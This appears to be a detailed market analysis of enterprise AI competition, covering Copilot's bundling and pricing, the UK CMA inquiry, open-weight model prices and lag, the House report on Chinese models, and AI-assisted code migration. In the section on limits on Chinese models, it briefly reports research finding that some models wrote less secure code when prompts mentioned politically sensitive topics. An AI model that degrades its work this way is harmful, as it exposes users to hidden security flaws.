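Most companies that pay OpenAI or Anthropic already have an office suite from Microsoft or Google, and both sell AI inside their suites. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. A customer can add it to an existing Microsoft agreement, and it can read the company's mail, documents and chats from the first day.

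Microsoft has used the Copilot name for several products. Copilot Chat comes free with most business subscriptions and answers questions using the web, while the paid version also draws on the customer's data. GitHub Copilot is a separate product for programmers. Foley reports in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (2026) that Microsoft is merging its consumer and business assistants into a single app.

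### How Copilot reaches a company's files

Microsoft describes Copilot as a combination of language models, the Office programs and the content in Microsoft Graph, the API through which software reads a company's mail, calendars, chats and files. Suppose a sales manager asks Copilot in Outlook what the company has promised a customer:

1. Copilot searches Graph for emails, meeting transcripts and documents about that customer.
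2. It leaves out anything the manager may not open, since Microsoft limits its answers to work content that the user has permission to see.
3. It sends the question and the passages it found to a language model.
4. It shows the model's answer in Outlook.

The second step uses the accounts and groups in Entra ID, so the IT department does not have to build a new set of permissions. The existing permissions may be wrong, though. A salary spreadsheet in a folder that everyone can open may go unnoticed for years until an assistant finds it. A careful company therefore checks its permissions first, and it would have to do the same before using a rival's assistant.

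Rivals can read Microsoft 365 data through Graph too. Some of their tools look up files when the user asks a question, while others keep a synchronised copy. In a May 2026 comparison, Microsoft points out that the copies kept by ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise reflect the permissions at the last synchronisation. If an employee leaves the payroll team at noon and the next synchronisation runs at midnight, the assistant could show that employee payroll files until then. Microsoft also reports that some rival tools did not apply its data-loss rules, which companies use to keep sensitive files from leaking. The comparison is sales material based on tests that Microsoft designed, but any tool that keeps a synchronised copy will have some delay in updating permissions.

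### Prices and bundles

A customer with an Enterprise Agreement can order Copilot mid-term without approving a new supplier. The list price is $30 per user per month. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, found in April that many were paying $18 to $24, a discount of 20% to 40%.

Microsoft also includes Copilot in its E7 suite, along with Agent 365, which lets an IT department register and control its AI agents. These are the list prices per user per month in mid-2026:

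| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $60 |
| Copilot | $30 |
| Entra Suite (extra sign-in and network security) | $12 |
| Agent 365 | $15 |
| **Bought separately** | **$117** |
| **E7** | **$99** |

A company that pays full price for E5 and Copilot spends $90, so it can move to E7 and get the other two products for $9 more. A rival that sells only agent management has to compete with that $9 rather than with Agent 365's standalone price of $15. If the company gets 30% off Copilot, moving to E7 costs $18 more, unless Microsoft discounts E7 as well. Channel Dive notes that the new bundles arrived as Microsoft was cutting its volume discounts.

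Agent 365 may matter more to Microsoft's position than its price suggests. A company that switches AI models still needs a list of its agents and rules on what each may do, and Microsoft would like companies to keep both in Agent 365.

Microsoft is adding usage charges on top of per-seat subscriptions. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to turn on usage billing by default from 1 December for Copilot Business, a version for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, or $40 at one cent per credit. Customers can have the limit set to zero, but under the default, a company with 100 users could owe up to $4,000 a month beyond its subscriptions.

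### How many companies buy Copilot and use it

Microsoft began selling Copilot to large companies in November 2023 but published no seat count until January 2026. The January figures come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), the July figure from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026), and the October total from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

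| 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | All paid Microsoft 365 business seats |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 450 million |
| April | 20 million | Not updated |
| July | Over 30 million | Not updated |
| October | Not updated | 470 million |

If the number of Copilot seats did not fall after July, at least 6.4% of business seats had Copilot by October, up from 3.3% in January. That is fast growth, but after three years more than nine in ten seats may still lack Copilot.

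The reasons for the growth are hard to separate. Microsoft added twice as many seats between April and July as in the previous quarter, but E7, a larger suite that includes Copilot, went on sale in May, so some customers may have acquired Copilot by buying the suite. By October E7 had millions of paid seats. Discounts and a few huge orders also helped. Munene's *Microsoft Copilot Reaches 20 Million Paid Seats as Enterprise Adoption Expands* reports 740,000 seats at Accenture, which is 3.7% of the April total.

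A paid seat may also go unused. Microsoft said in October that Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but it did not say how many there were, so these figures don't show how many paid seats are in use. Companies can examine their own audit logs, but many of the recorded events are automatic, such as Word summarising a document when someone opens it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026).

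Independent measurements of Copilot are scarce and old. Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested 1,000 licences in late 2024 and counted slightly more than one Copilot action per user per working day. In a larger government trial in the same months, staff estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. Microsoft has changed Copilot a great deal since then, so both results are weak evidence of how people use it now.

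### Models as replaceable parts

Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that it was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report in The Information that Charles Lamanna persuaded Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to pay Anthropic for its models as well. "At the time, that was heresy," recalled Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, since Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology.

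Copilot users can now choose which model they use. Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) describes the choice between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and by November buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) was comparing Claude with Grok in the same menu. But few people seem to choose. According to Millward, 90% of Copilot queries go through an automatic mode that picks a model based on quality, speed and cost. Microsoft did not say how often this mode picks each vendor's models.

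This leaves the model vendor with very little hold on the customer. Suppose Copilot's automatic mode sends 40% of a company's requests to Claude. OpenAI then releases a model that does most of those tasks equally well for less, and Microsoft reduces Claude's share to 10%. Anthropic loses three-quarters of its business from that company. The company doesn't have to sign a contract or test the new model, because Microsoft has already tested it for all its customers. By contrast, moving the customer-service agent to another vendor took 1,400 hours.

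Nadella argues that such routing keeps customers from getting stuck with one model. That is true, but a customer's permissions, agents and past conversations remain with Microsoft. Model makers are in a position similar to that of PC makers in the 1990s, when a company could replace its Compaq machines with Dells and keep using Windows and all its programs.

But Microsoft can treat models this way only while several are good enough. In 2025 its main supplier's models were apparently not good enough for spreadsheets and slides, so it had to pay one of that supplier's competitors. A vendor whose model is clearly better at something customers care about can still charge Microsoft a good price.

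### Does distribution beat quality?

Microsoft can offer Copilot to 470 million business users, more than any AI vendor can reach. That advantage does not seem to be enough to win the market, because separate AI products have not struggled against Copilot as Slack did against Teams.

OpenAI and Anthropic have done much better than Slack. OpenAI started with no installed base in business software and reported more than 7 million workplace seats in November 2025, two months before Microsoft announced 15 million Copilot seats. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell to more than 40% of the businesses that Ramp tracks, even though nearly all of those businesses must already have had an office suite. At the full price of $30 a month, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Anthropic now takes in more than that in a quarter, although much of it comes from software development and other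 work that Copilot for Office does not do.

Price explains part of the difference. Unlike Teams, Copilot costs as much as many competing products, so a company that wants an AI assistant has to pay either way and has reason to compare the options.

Coding tools are the clearest case of a better product beating better distribution. Microsoft owns GitHub, where programmers store and review code. A submission to the CMA by an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of developers used GitHub. GitHub Copilot has been on general sale since 2022, years before its main competitors. It had 4.7 million paying subscribers in early 2026, up 75% in a year, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Reports Copilot Usage Jump and 15 Million Paid Seats*. If all of them paid the business plan's $19 a month, Copilot would earn about $1.1 billion a year. Claude Code, which Anthropic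 first released in 2025, was earning at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026.

Unlike most buyers of business software, programmers can run the code and see within minutes whether an assistant has done the job, and many choose their own tools. Code is also plain text that any vendor's agent can read, so owning GitHub gives Microsoft less of an advantage in programming than hosting email and meeting records gives it in office work.

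Within Office, distribution seems to count for more. Use of Anthropic's Claude features for Word, Excel and Outlook is stalling compared with Copilot's, according to The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*. *Microsoft-Daten* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports the same finding from the same internal figures, so it is not independent confirmation. The figures are Microsoft's own and favor its product, and they may miss people who do the work in Claude's own app and only open the finished file in Excel. Microsoft evidently still takes the threat seriously. In the same month, it prepared new Copilot and Azure features meant to fend off Anthropic and other competitors, according to The Information's *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs*.

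### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google went further with bundling. Until January 2025, business customers of Workspace, its suite of email, documents and video calls, paid extra for the Gemini assistant. Google then added most of Gemini's features to the regular business plans and raised the plans' prices. The Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user per month. Before the change, that plan and the cheaper Gemini add-on together cost $32.

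A company with 1,000 users pays $24,000 more a year whether or not anyone uses Gemini. If it chooses another vendor's assistant at $25 per user per month, it pays another $300,000 a year and gets no refund for not using Gemini. Bundling Gemini this way is much closer to what Microsoft did with Teams than to how it sells Copilot.

Bundling an AI model is riskier than bundling a chat program because the seller has to pay for the computing behind every answer. If an average request cost one cent (an invented figure), the extra $2 would pay for 200 requests per employee per month, or about ten each working day. An employee running an agent on long tasks could use that up in an hour. Google can therefore include light use for everyone, but it has to limit heavy use or charge for it. Microsoft deals with the same problem by combining free chat, paid seats and usage fees.

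The bundle also makes adoption harder to judge. Every customer on these plans has Gemini, so the number of customers does not show how many would have chosen it, and payment records like Ramp's do not separate the $2 from the rest of the bill. Google has less to gain from such a bundle than Microsoft would, because Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for online office suites in large organisations, according to an estimate cited by the anonymous AI provider. Google owns both the suite and the model, so it does not have to share the revenue with a supplier, but its customers cannot use the $2 to buy Claude.

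### Can rival assistants reach Microsoft 365 on equal terms?

When Britain's CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft in May, it said customers should be able to mix software and AI services from competing suppliers. Its roadmap, published on 16 October, lists areas where it would gather more evidence and consider intervening if it designates Microsoft. One question is whether Copilot's rivals can compete on equal terms, which depends largely on their access to the same data.

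The anonymous provider of AI services argued in June that they cannot. Its main example is Work IQ, the part of Copilot that assembles information about a company's people, roles, documents and messages. Other vendors' agents can connect to Work IQ through the Model Context Protocol, but only if the customer has a Copilot licence. The provider wrote that ordinary access through Graph does not appear to match what Copilot gets from Teams meetings, protected files and documents open on the user's screen.

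If a rival charges $25 per user and its agent needs Work IQ to do the job properly, the customer pays $55 for both products or $30 for Copilot alone. Adding the rival's agent to Copilot therefore has to be worth at least $25 per user to the customer. PC makers faced the same problem under Microsoft's per-processor licence.

The provider wants the CMA to make Microsoft offer rivals equivalent access without a Copilot licence, stop giving Copilot better placement in the Office programs, and stop bundling it with them. It also suggests limiting Microsoft's own AI products to the public APIs that outsiders use. Microsoft would then have to maintain those APIs well because Copilot would depend on them, and the CMA would not need to judge every complaint about a missing feature. But Microsoft could not release a new Copilot feature until it had built and documented a public version of whatever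 the feature relied on.

In its sales material, Microsoft also argues that outside tools may expose files that Copilot would protect, a more specific defence than its general objections to the CMA's case. This is a serious concern for a bank or a hospital. But if rivals ignore a company's protection rules partly because Microsoft gives them inferior access, better access would reduce the danger, except with tools that keep their own copy of the files.

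Microsoft can also tell customers who prefer Claude that they can already select it in Copilot. Whichever model they choose, Microsoft still supplies the assistant, sets the price and hosts the agents.

In the similar dispute over Windows servers, the European Commission could order Microsoft to document protocols that office networks would keep using for years. Copilot changes much faster, so a list of the data that Microsoft must share could be out of date before the CMA finished writing it. The proposal to limit Copilot to Microsoft's public APIs avoids this problem, because rivals' access would improve whenever Copilot's did.

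## Cheap and open-weight models: which comes first, embedding or price competition

Microsoft can change the models behind Copilot because several are good enough for most office work, and some of the cheapest are open-weight. While a company builds more around one vendor's model, other models improve and their prices fall. A frontier AI vendor can rely on embedding to keep its customers only if their switching costs grow faster than the benefit of switching.

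### How fast the price of a given ability falls

The average price per token on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, stayed roughly constant in 2025, but only because customers kept moving to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had dropped by a factor of about 1,000, so a job that once cost $10,000 a month would cost about $10. If that drop took two and a half years, the price fell by about 94% a year.

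Open-weight models are cheap partly because many firms can sell the same one. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which 16 hosts offered on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. A host that charges much more than it spends on computing loses customers to the other 15.

How much a company saves by using an open-weight model depends on which models are compared. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. By November 2026 open-weight models cost about 75% less on average, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written digest of a post by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The saving is smaller among the best models. In September the best open model cost 40% less than the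 best closed one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In July the investor Tunguz calculated that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, then seven months old. The strongest open models are huge (Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), so they are expensive to run even when the weights are free.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

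The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

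Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for cybersecurity and for working out from photos how to assemble furniture. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private, meaning the questions are not public.

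| What the estimate measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Overall ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| Overall ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
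| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier shrank quickly for a while. Nagle and Yue found that, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, open models took 27 weeks to catch up in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks a year later. Since then, the lag seems to have held fairly steady. Epoch AI's overall estimates show no further narrowing, although AISI's cybersecurity figure is down from 6–10 months.

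### Why did customers pay more in 2025?

Despite the price difference, open models had less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models had about 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue between May and September. Some customers were paying for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculated that moving all such work to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated that customers would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025.

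That figure assumes that a model with a higher benchmark score is at least as useful, and the private benchmarks give reason to doubt that. A model can do well on public tests because its developers trained it to, or because the questions are all over the internet and ended up in its training data. If open models are really eight to ten months behind, many customers who seemed to be overpaying were buying a better product.

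Reliability is a related explanation. An agent that leaves out part of a tool request, as Kimi K3 often did in one harness, can fail at a task it is otherwise capable of doing. In the customer-service example, the model costs $0.20 per conversation and a failure costs $5. A free model that failed in five more of every 100 conversations would add an average of $0.25 per conversation in failure costs, more than the $0.20 it saved.

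Nagle and Yue also suggest brand loyalty, lack of information, switching costs and reluctance to use foreign models as explanations, but their data can't separate the effects of these. Switching costs are the least convincing explanation, because changing models on OpenRouter is easy. A bank may also want a supplier that provides support when something breaks and accepts liability for leaked data.

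### Open models take most of OpenRouter's tokens

In the year to November 2026, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 26.8% to 71.7%, according to the digest of Hugging Face's post. Consistent with this, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). On a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel, open-weight models' share reached 56% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

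Whatever held open models back in 2025 did not last. This is probably because they became good enough for many tasks during the year, not because they caught up with the frontier, since that gap hardly changed. Developers may also have found new uses that make sense only when tokens are very cheap.

The frontier vendors lost less than these shares suggest. If open models cost a quarter as much per token as closed ones, their 71.7% of tokens accounts for only about 39% of spending. Use of closed models also kept growing. Their 28.3% share is about 59 trillion tokens a week, so they now handle roughly as many tokens every two weeks as the entire marketplace did in 2025.

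OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund) estimates that its July revenue was equivalent to $140 million a year. If all of that came from its usual fee of about 5.5%, its customers were spending roughly $2.5 billion a year on models. Anthropic takes in more than that every two weeks or so at its third-quarter pace. Neither figure covers companies that run open models on their own servers. Lambert, who tracks these models closely, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

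The cheap models do not retain their users very well either. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65% in a week. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were the only models from Anthropic or OpenAI in the top ten, but use of Opus rose by 46%.

### The stay-or-leave condition over time

For AI models, all three terms of the stay-or-leave condition change from year to year. With a planning period of one year, the condition in year *t* is

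**yearly saving on fees(*t*) < switching cost(*t*) + yearly value of the quality gap(*t*)**

The following illustration applies this to the customer-service agent, which costs $480,000 a year in model fees. All the numbers are assumptions:

- An open-weight rival charges 75% less, which would save $360,000 a year.
- Switching costs $140,000 at first and $60,000 more each year, as the company adds prompts, connectors and notes.
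- The rival's agent at first resolves four percentage points fewer conversations. Each point costs the company $120,000 a year in staff time.

In the first case the rival catches up by one point a year, and in the second by two.

| Year | Switching cost | Slow catch-up: gap + switching cost | Fast catch-up: gap + switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140,000 | $620,000 | $620,000 |
| 1 | $200,000 | $560,000 | $440,000 |
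| 2 | $260,000 | $500,000 | **$260,000** |
| 3 | $320,000 | $440,000 | – |
| 4 | $380,000 | $380,000 | – |
| 5 | $440,000 | $440,000 | – |

At the start, the company would stay even if the rival were free. If the rival catches up slowly, the company never leaves, because by the time the rival is just as good, in year 4, switching costs $380,000 and would save only $360,000. If the rival catches up quickly, it is just as good by year 2, when switching costs only $260,000, and the company leaves.

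The two cases differ only in how fast the rival catches up. The switching cost reaches $360,000 after three years and eight months, so the rival has to catch up before then. If catching up took ten months, the upper end of the estimates for private benchmarks, the switching cost would have to grow by more than $264,000 a year for the vendor to keep the customer.

Open-weight models should therefore win this customer if the job stays the same. The slow case is realistic only if the frontier vendor's newer models keep getting better at this particular job, so that the rival has to match a rising standard. That is plausible for an agent that gradually takes on refund disputes and fraud cases, but less so for one that only tells people where their parcel is.

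Even in the slow case, the company would leave in year 3 if it planned two years ahead. It would also leave then if it timed the move for just before its current model was retired, because staying would cost $87,000 in testing and repairs anyway.

The vendor can also keep the customer by charging less. In year 2 of the fast case, a price cut of just over $100,000, or 21%, would be enough. The company would then stay for years and appear loyal in a survey of vendor changes, but the vendor would earn a fifth less from it. Extra use probably wouldn't make up for the cut. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts a model's price by 10%, the model's use at that host rises by slightly more than 10%, and some of that increase presumably comes from other hosts.

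### Cutting the AI bill without leaving

Many companies came under pressure to control their AI spending in 2026. Asplund mentions an interview about the end of "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as many tokens as possible, with Augusto Marietti, whose company Kong sells software for managing model traffic. On two model marketplaces, Vercel's average price per token fell by 23.2% in August, and OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% after March as customers moved to cheaper models. In 2025 customers had spent their savings on better models, but many on these marketplaces now seem to be keeping part of the savings.

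A company can save money without replacing its main vendor by routing easy requests to a cheap model. Suppose a router sends 70% of the agent's 200,000 monthly conversations to an open-weight model at $0.05 each and the rest to the frontier model at $0.20:

| Per year | Frontier model only | With routing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier vendor's fees | $480,000 | $144,000 |
| Open-weight model's fees | $0 | $84,000 |
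| Failures from misrouted conversations | $0 | $84,000 |
| **Total** | **$480,000** | **$312,000** |

The third row shows the case where 1% of the conversations sent to the cheap model fail because they needed the better one. The company saves $168,000 a year, although preparing the second model could use up $140,000 of that in the first year. The frontier vendor keeps the customer but loses 70% of its revenue from that customer.

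Routing also makes the stay-or-leave condition apply to each task separately. Being embedded in the handling of fraud cases doesn't protect what a vendor earns from answering parcel questions.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees examined three companies in detail, including Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only when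 an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Neither fact shows how much American companies depend on these models, because the committees did not choose the three companies at random and many downloads are for experimenting.

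The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warned that removing the AI models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But in the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they use "years" for the earlier kind of technology and write that replacing products derived from an AI model "can take months of work".

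DoorDash itself told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The Pentagon needed about six months to replace Claude. Cheap models evidently become embedded for the same reasons as expensive ones, since the connectors and tests around a model take the same work whatever its tokens cost.

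But embedding gives the developer of an open-weight model much less power over price. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. If their hosting company raised its prices, they could run the same model elsewhere without repeating any tests. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it indefinitely, much as owners of a permanent Office licence could keep running an old version.

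The committees expect the developers to try to charge for later models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Giving models away now and charging later would fit Farrell and Klemperer's account of introductory discounts. But a developer could charge only for the improvement over the version its customers already have, and only as long as no other open-weight model offered the same improvement for less.

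### Does a lead of a few months keep its value?

Frontier vendors can argue that customers pay to have the best model available. Each time open models catch up, a new closed model moves ahead, and for the most valuable work a small difference in quality is worth more than the whole model bill, as at the start of the illustration. Their sales support this argument. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, while open-weight models were taking over usage on OpenRouter and Vercel.

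Mozilla expresses the lead of closed models in terms of task length, using data from the evaluator METR. METR estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. A lag of 4.4 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. When Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, the best open model could therefore handle tasks of about seven. A software company with many ten-hour tasks had a good reason to pay for Claude, while one with two-hour tasks had much less reason to.

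The lead could also grow. In September, US agencies concluded that six Chinese developers had trained their models on answers collected on an industrial scale from American models, a practice called distillation. If the American vendors found a way to stop this, their rivals might take longer to catch up. But Mozilla finds that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though Epoch AI's measurements don't show this happening yet.

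The argument against the frontier vendors is that most tasks will eventually not require the best model. Demirer and colleagues ranked the tokens used in 2025 by the ability of the model that produced them. Even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the best available. Programmers used models close to the frontier, but people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. Once a model translates well enough for a company's purposes, a better one is worth little extra.

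Both arguments can be right, because one is mainly about money and the other about tokens. A frontier vendor's revenue depends on whether customers find new uses for its best model faster than they move existing uses to cheaper models. So far they have, at least at Anthropic. But this revenue comes from being ahead, so it would be at risk if the vendor fell behind for a year. Microsoft's Office revenue, by contrast, survived much longer periods in which rivals had comparable products.

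### Limits on Chinese models, and American alternatives

Open weights remove some of the risks of using a Chinese supplier. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, its customers' messages need not go to China, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the danger to user data. The developer could still have trained something unwanted into the model. War on the Rocks points out that Chinese AI companies are subject to China's National Intelligence Law and may have to assist the country's intelligence agencies. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

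The United States has no general ban on Chinese models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. They also want software sellers to list the AI models in their products, which would help buyers like Cursor's customers. These are only recommendations, and the committees consulted frontier AI developers, some of which compete with the Chinese models.

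The possibility of a future ban is unlikely to deter many companies by itself. If the company in the illustration saw a 20% chance that it would have to replace its open-weight model within a year, at a cost of $140,000, the expected cost would be $28,000, compared with a saving of $360,000. A federal contractor risks more because it could lose its contracts.

American companies also release open-weight models. Thinking Machines published Inkling in July 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is free on OpenRouter, ranked ninth there in early December. But in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of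 Chinese ones. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the aim as sparing companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

A ban on Chinese models would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from much of their price competition, at least until American open-weight models were as good as the Chinese ones. Suppose the company in the fast case could switch only to an American open-weight model that always stayed one percentage point behind the frontier vendor's. In year 2, the gap and the switching cost would total $380,000, more than the $360,000 saving. The switching cost would keep rising after that, so the company would never leave.

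## AI that does the migration: are switching costs falling for all software

Much of the cost of changing suppliers is the labour of converting files, rewriting programs and reconnecting systems, and AI agents can now do a good deal of that work. *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* (Sobrado, 2026) argues that customers can therefore negotiate harder. If so, this should apply to AI vendors' customers as well as Microsoft's.

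| Part of the cost | What an agent can do | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and integrations | Translate code, rebuild connections, write tests | Deciding whether an odd rule in the old system is a mistake |
| Data | Convert files and compare the records | Getting the data out, and dealing with partners who still use the old format |
| Training | Write guides and answer questions | Staff time, and in some countries the consent of staff representatives |
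| Certification | Prepare the documents | Approval by a regulator or auditor |
| Contract | Find the notice dates and exit fees | Paying the fees |
| Liability | Test more thoroughly | Somebody has to answer for the errors |

Suppose agents halve the cost of converting data and rebuilding integrations for the 1,000-seat company whose rival supplier would save it $432,000 over three years:

| Switching cost | By hand | With agents |
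|---|---|---|
| Learning | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Data conversion | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Integration | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Contractual penalty | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Risk of failure | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$480,000** | **$380,000** |

The company now leaves instead of staying, unless the incumbent cuts its price from $30 to about $28.50. So the company can gain from cheaper migration without migrating, as Sobrado suggests. But this result depends on the risk of disruption. If a hurried conversion raised the chance of a $1 million disruption from 5% to 11%, the total would be $440,000 and the company would stay at the old price.

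### Google's migrations

The assumption that agents halve the work comes from Google. Its advertising business identified users, campaigns and other items by 32-bit numbers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, and it was going to run out of them. Moving to 64 bits means changing all the code that stores, reads or tests the number. Google had once done this by hand for a single type of number, which took about two years.

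Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe how a language model helped with 39 more:

1. An index of Google's code finds the places that use the number, then the places that depend on those.
2. A version of Gemini rewrites each file.
3. Software throws out the new file if it doesn't compile or fails its tests.
4. A developer checks and corrects the changes, and the teams that own the code approve them.

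Three developers finished the job in twelve months with 595 code changes. The model wrote 36% of the changes alone and started another 38% that people then edited. People did the remaining 26% by hand, often because the model had only reformatted a file or added comments. The model also did badly in Dart, a programming language that was rare in its training data.

The developers estimated they saved half the time. This figure is rough because nobody tracked their hours, there was no comparison group, and the developers had helped shape the tool.

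Google had similar results in other migrations. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company moved 5,359 test files to a newer Java testing library in three months, and that about 87% of the code the AI wrote was committed unchanged. In a third project, which replaced an old Java library for dates and times, senior engineers estimated the saving at 89%. The estimate covers only small groups of files that could move together, and the large groups were still causing problems.

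Both papers describe models that are well out of date, so a current agent would presumably get more of the code right, but it would do less about delays in review and release. The 595 changes went to 306 reviewers on 149 teams. For the test files, Google limited how many changes it produced each week because reviewers couldn't keep up. Two of the 39 numbers affected so many systems that Google released the changes slowly and watched for problems, and the tool didn't speed that up.

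If a migration takes 50 days of writing code, 30 of review and 20 of careful release, an agent that writes the code instantly still leaves the 50 days of review and release. A better model can reduce the review too, but only if the reviewers trust it.

Bloomberg ran into the same limit with newer tools. According to *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026), its system proposed changes much faster than the teams that owned the code could absorb them. Many proposals got no decision, partly because the teams had more urgent work. The system succeeded 80% of the time on one well-defined type of code repository. For many other repositories, the source code was not enough, because it doesn't fully show what a program needs when it runs.

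These were all moves within one company, which owned the code and could run its tests. A company that leaves Microsoft has neither Microsoft's code nor its tests, so it would have to write tests for whatever it relies on.

### COBOL and other old systems

Many banks and government agencies still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. IBM and Amazon sell AI tools for moving these programs to newer languages. But most independent evidence on these tools comes from experiments, and few public accounts of a completed move seem to include its costs and error rates.

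The experiments give some idea of why. *SEDCoT* (2026) points out that far less COBOL than Java or Python is publicly available for training, so models translate it less accurately. It also argues that translated code must be readable as well as correct, because staff will have to maintain it for years. Language models produce fairly readable code compared with older, rule-based converters.

The worst errors are the ones that tests miss. A COBOL field with room for five digits may drop the first digit when a total passes 99,999, while the same number in Python grows to six digits. Every test with smaller totals will pass. *IRONPROOF* (2026) addresses this by using a rule-based program to translate the code and a mathematical solver to compare the result with a model of the original. The solver either proves that the two behave alike or finds an input on which they differ, in which case a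 language model can attempt a repair. This proof covers only the code, and *IRONPROOF* also lists regulation, disruption and a shortage of skilled people among the reasons these projects are hard.

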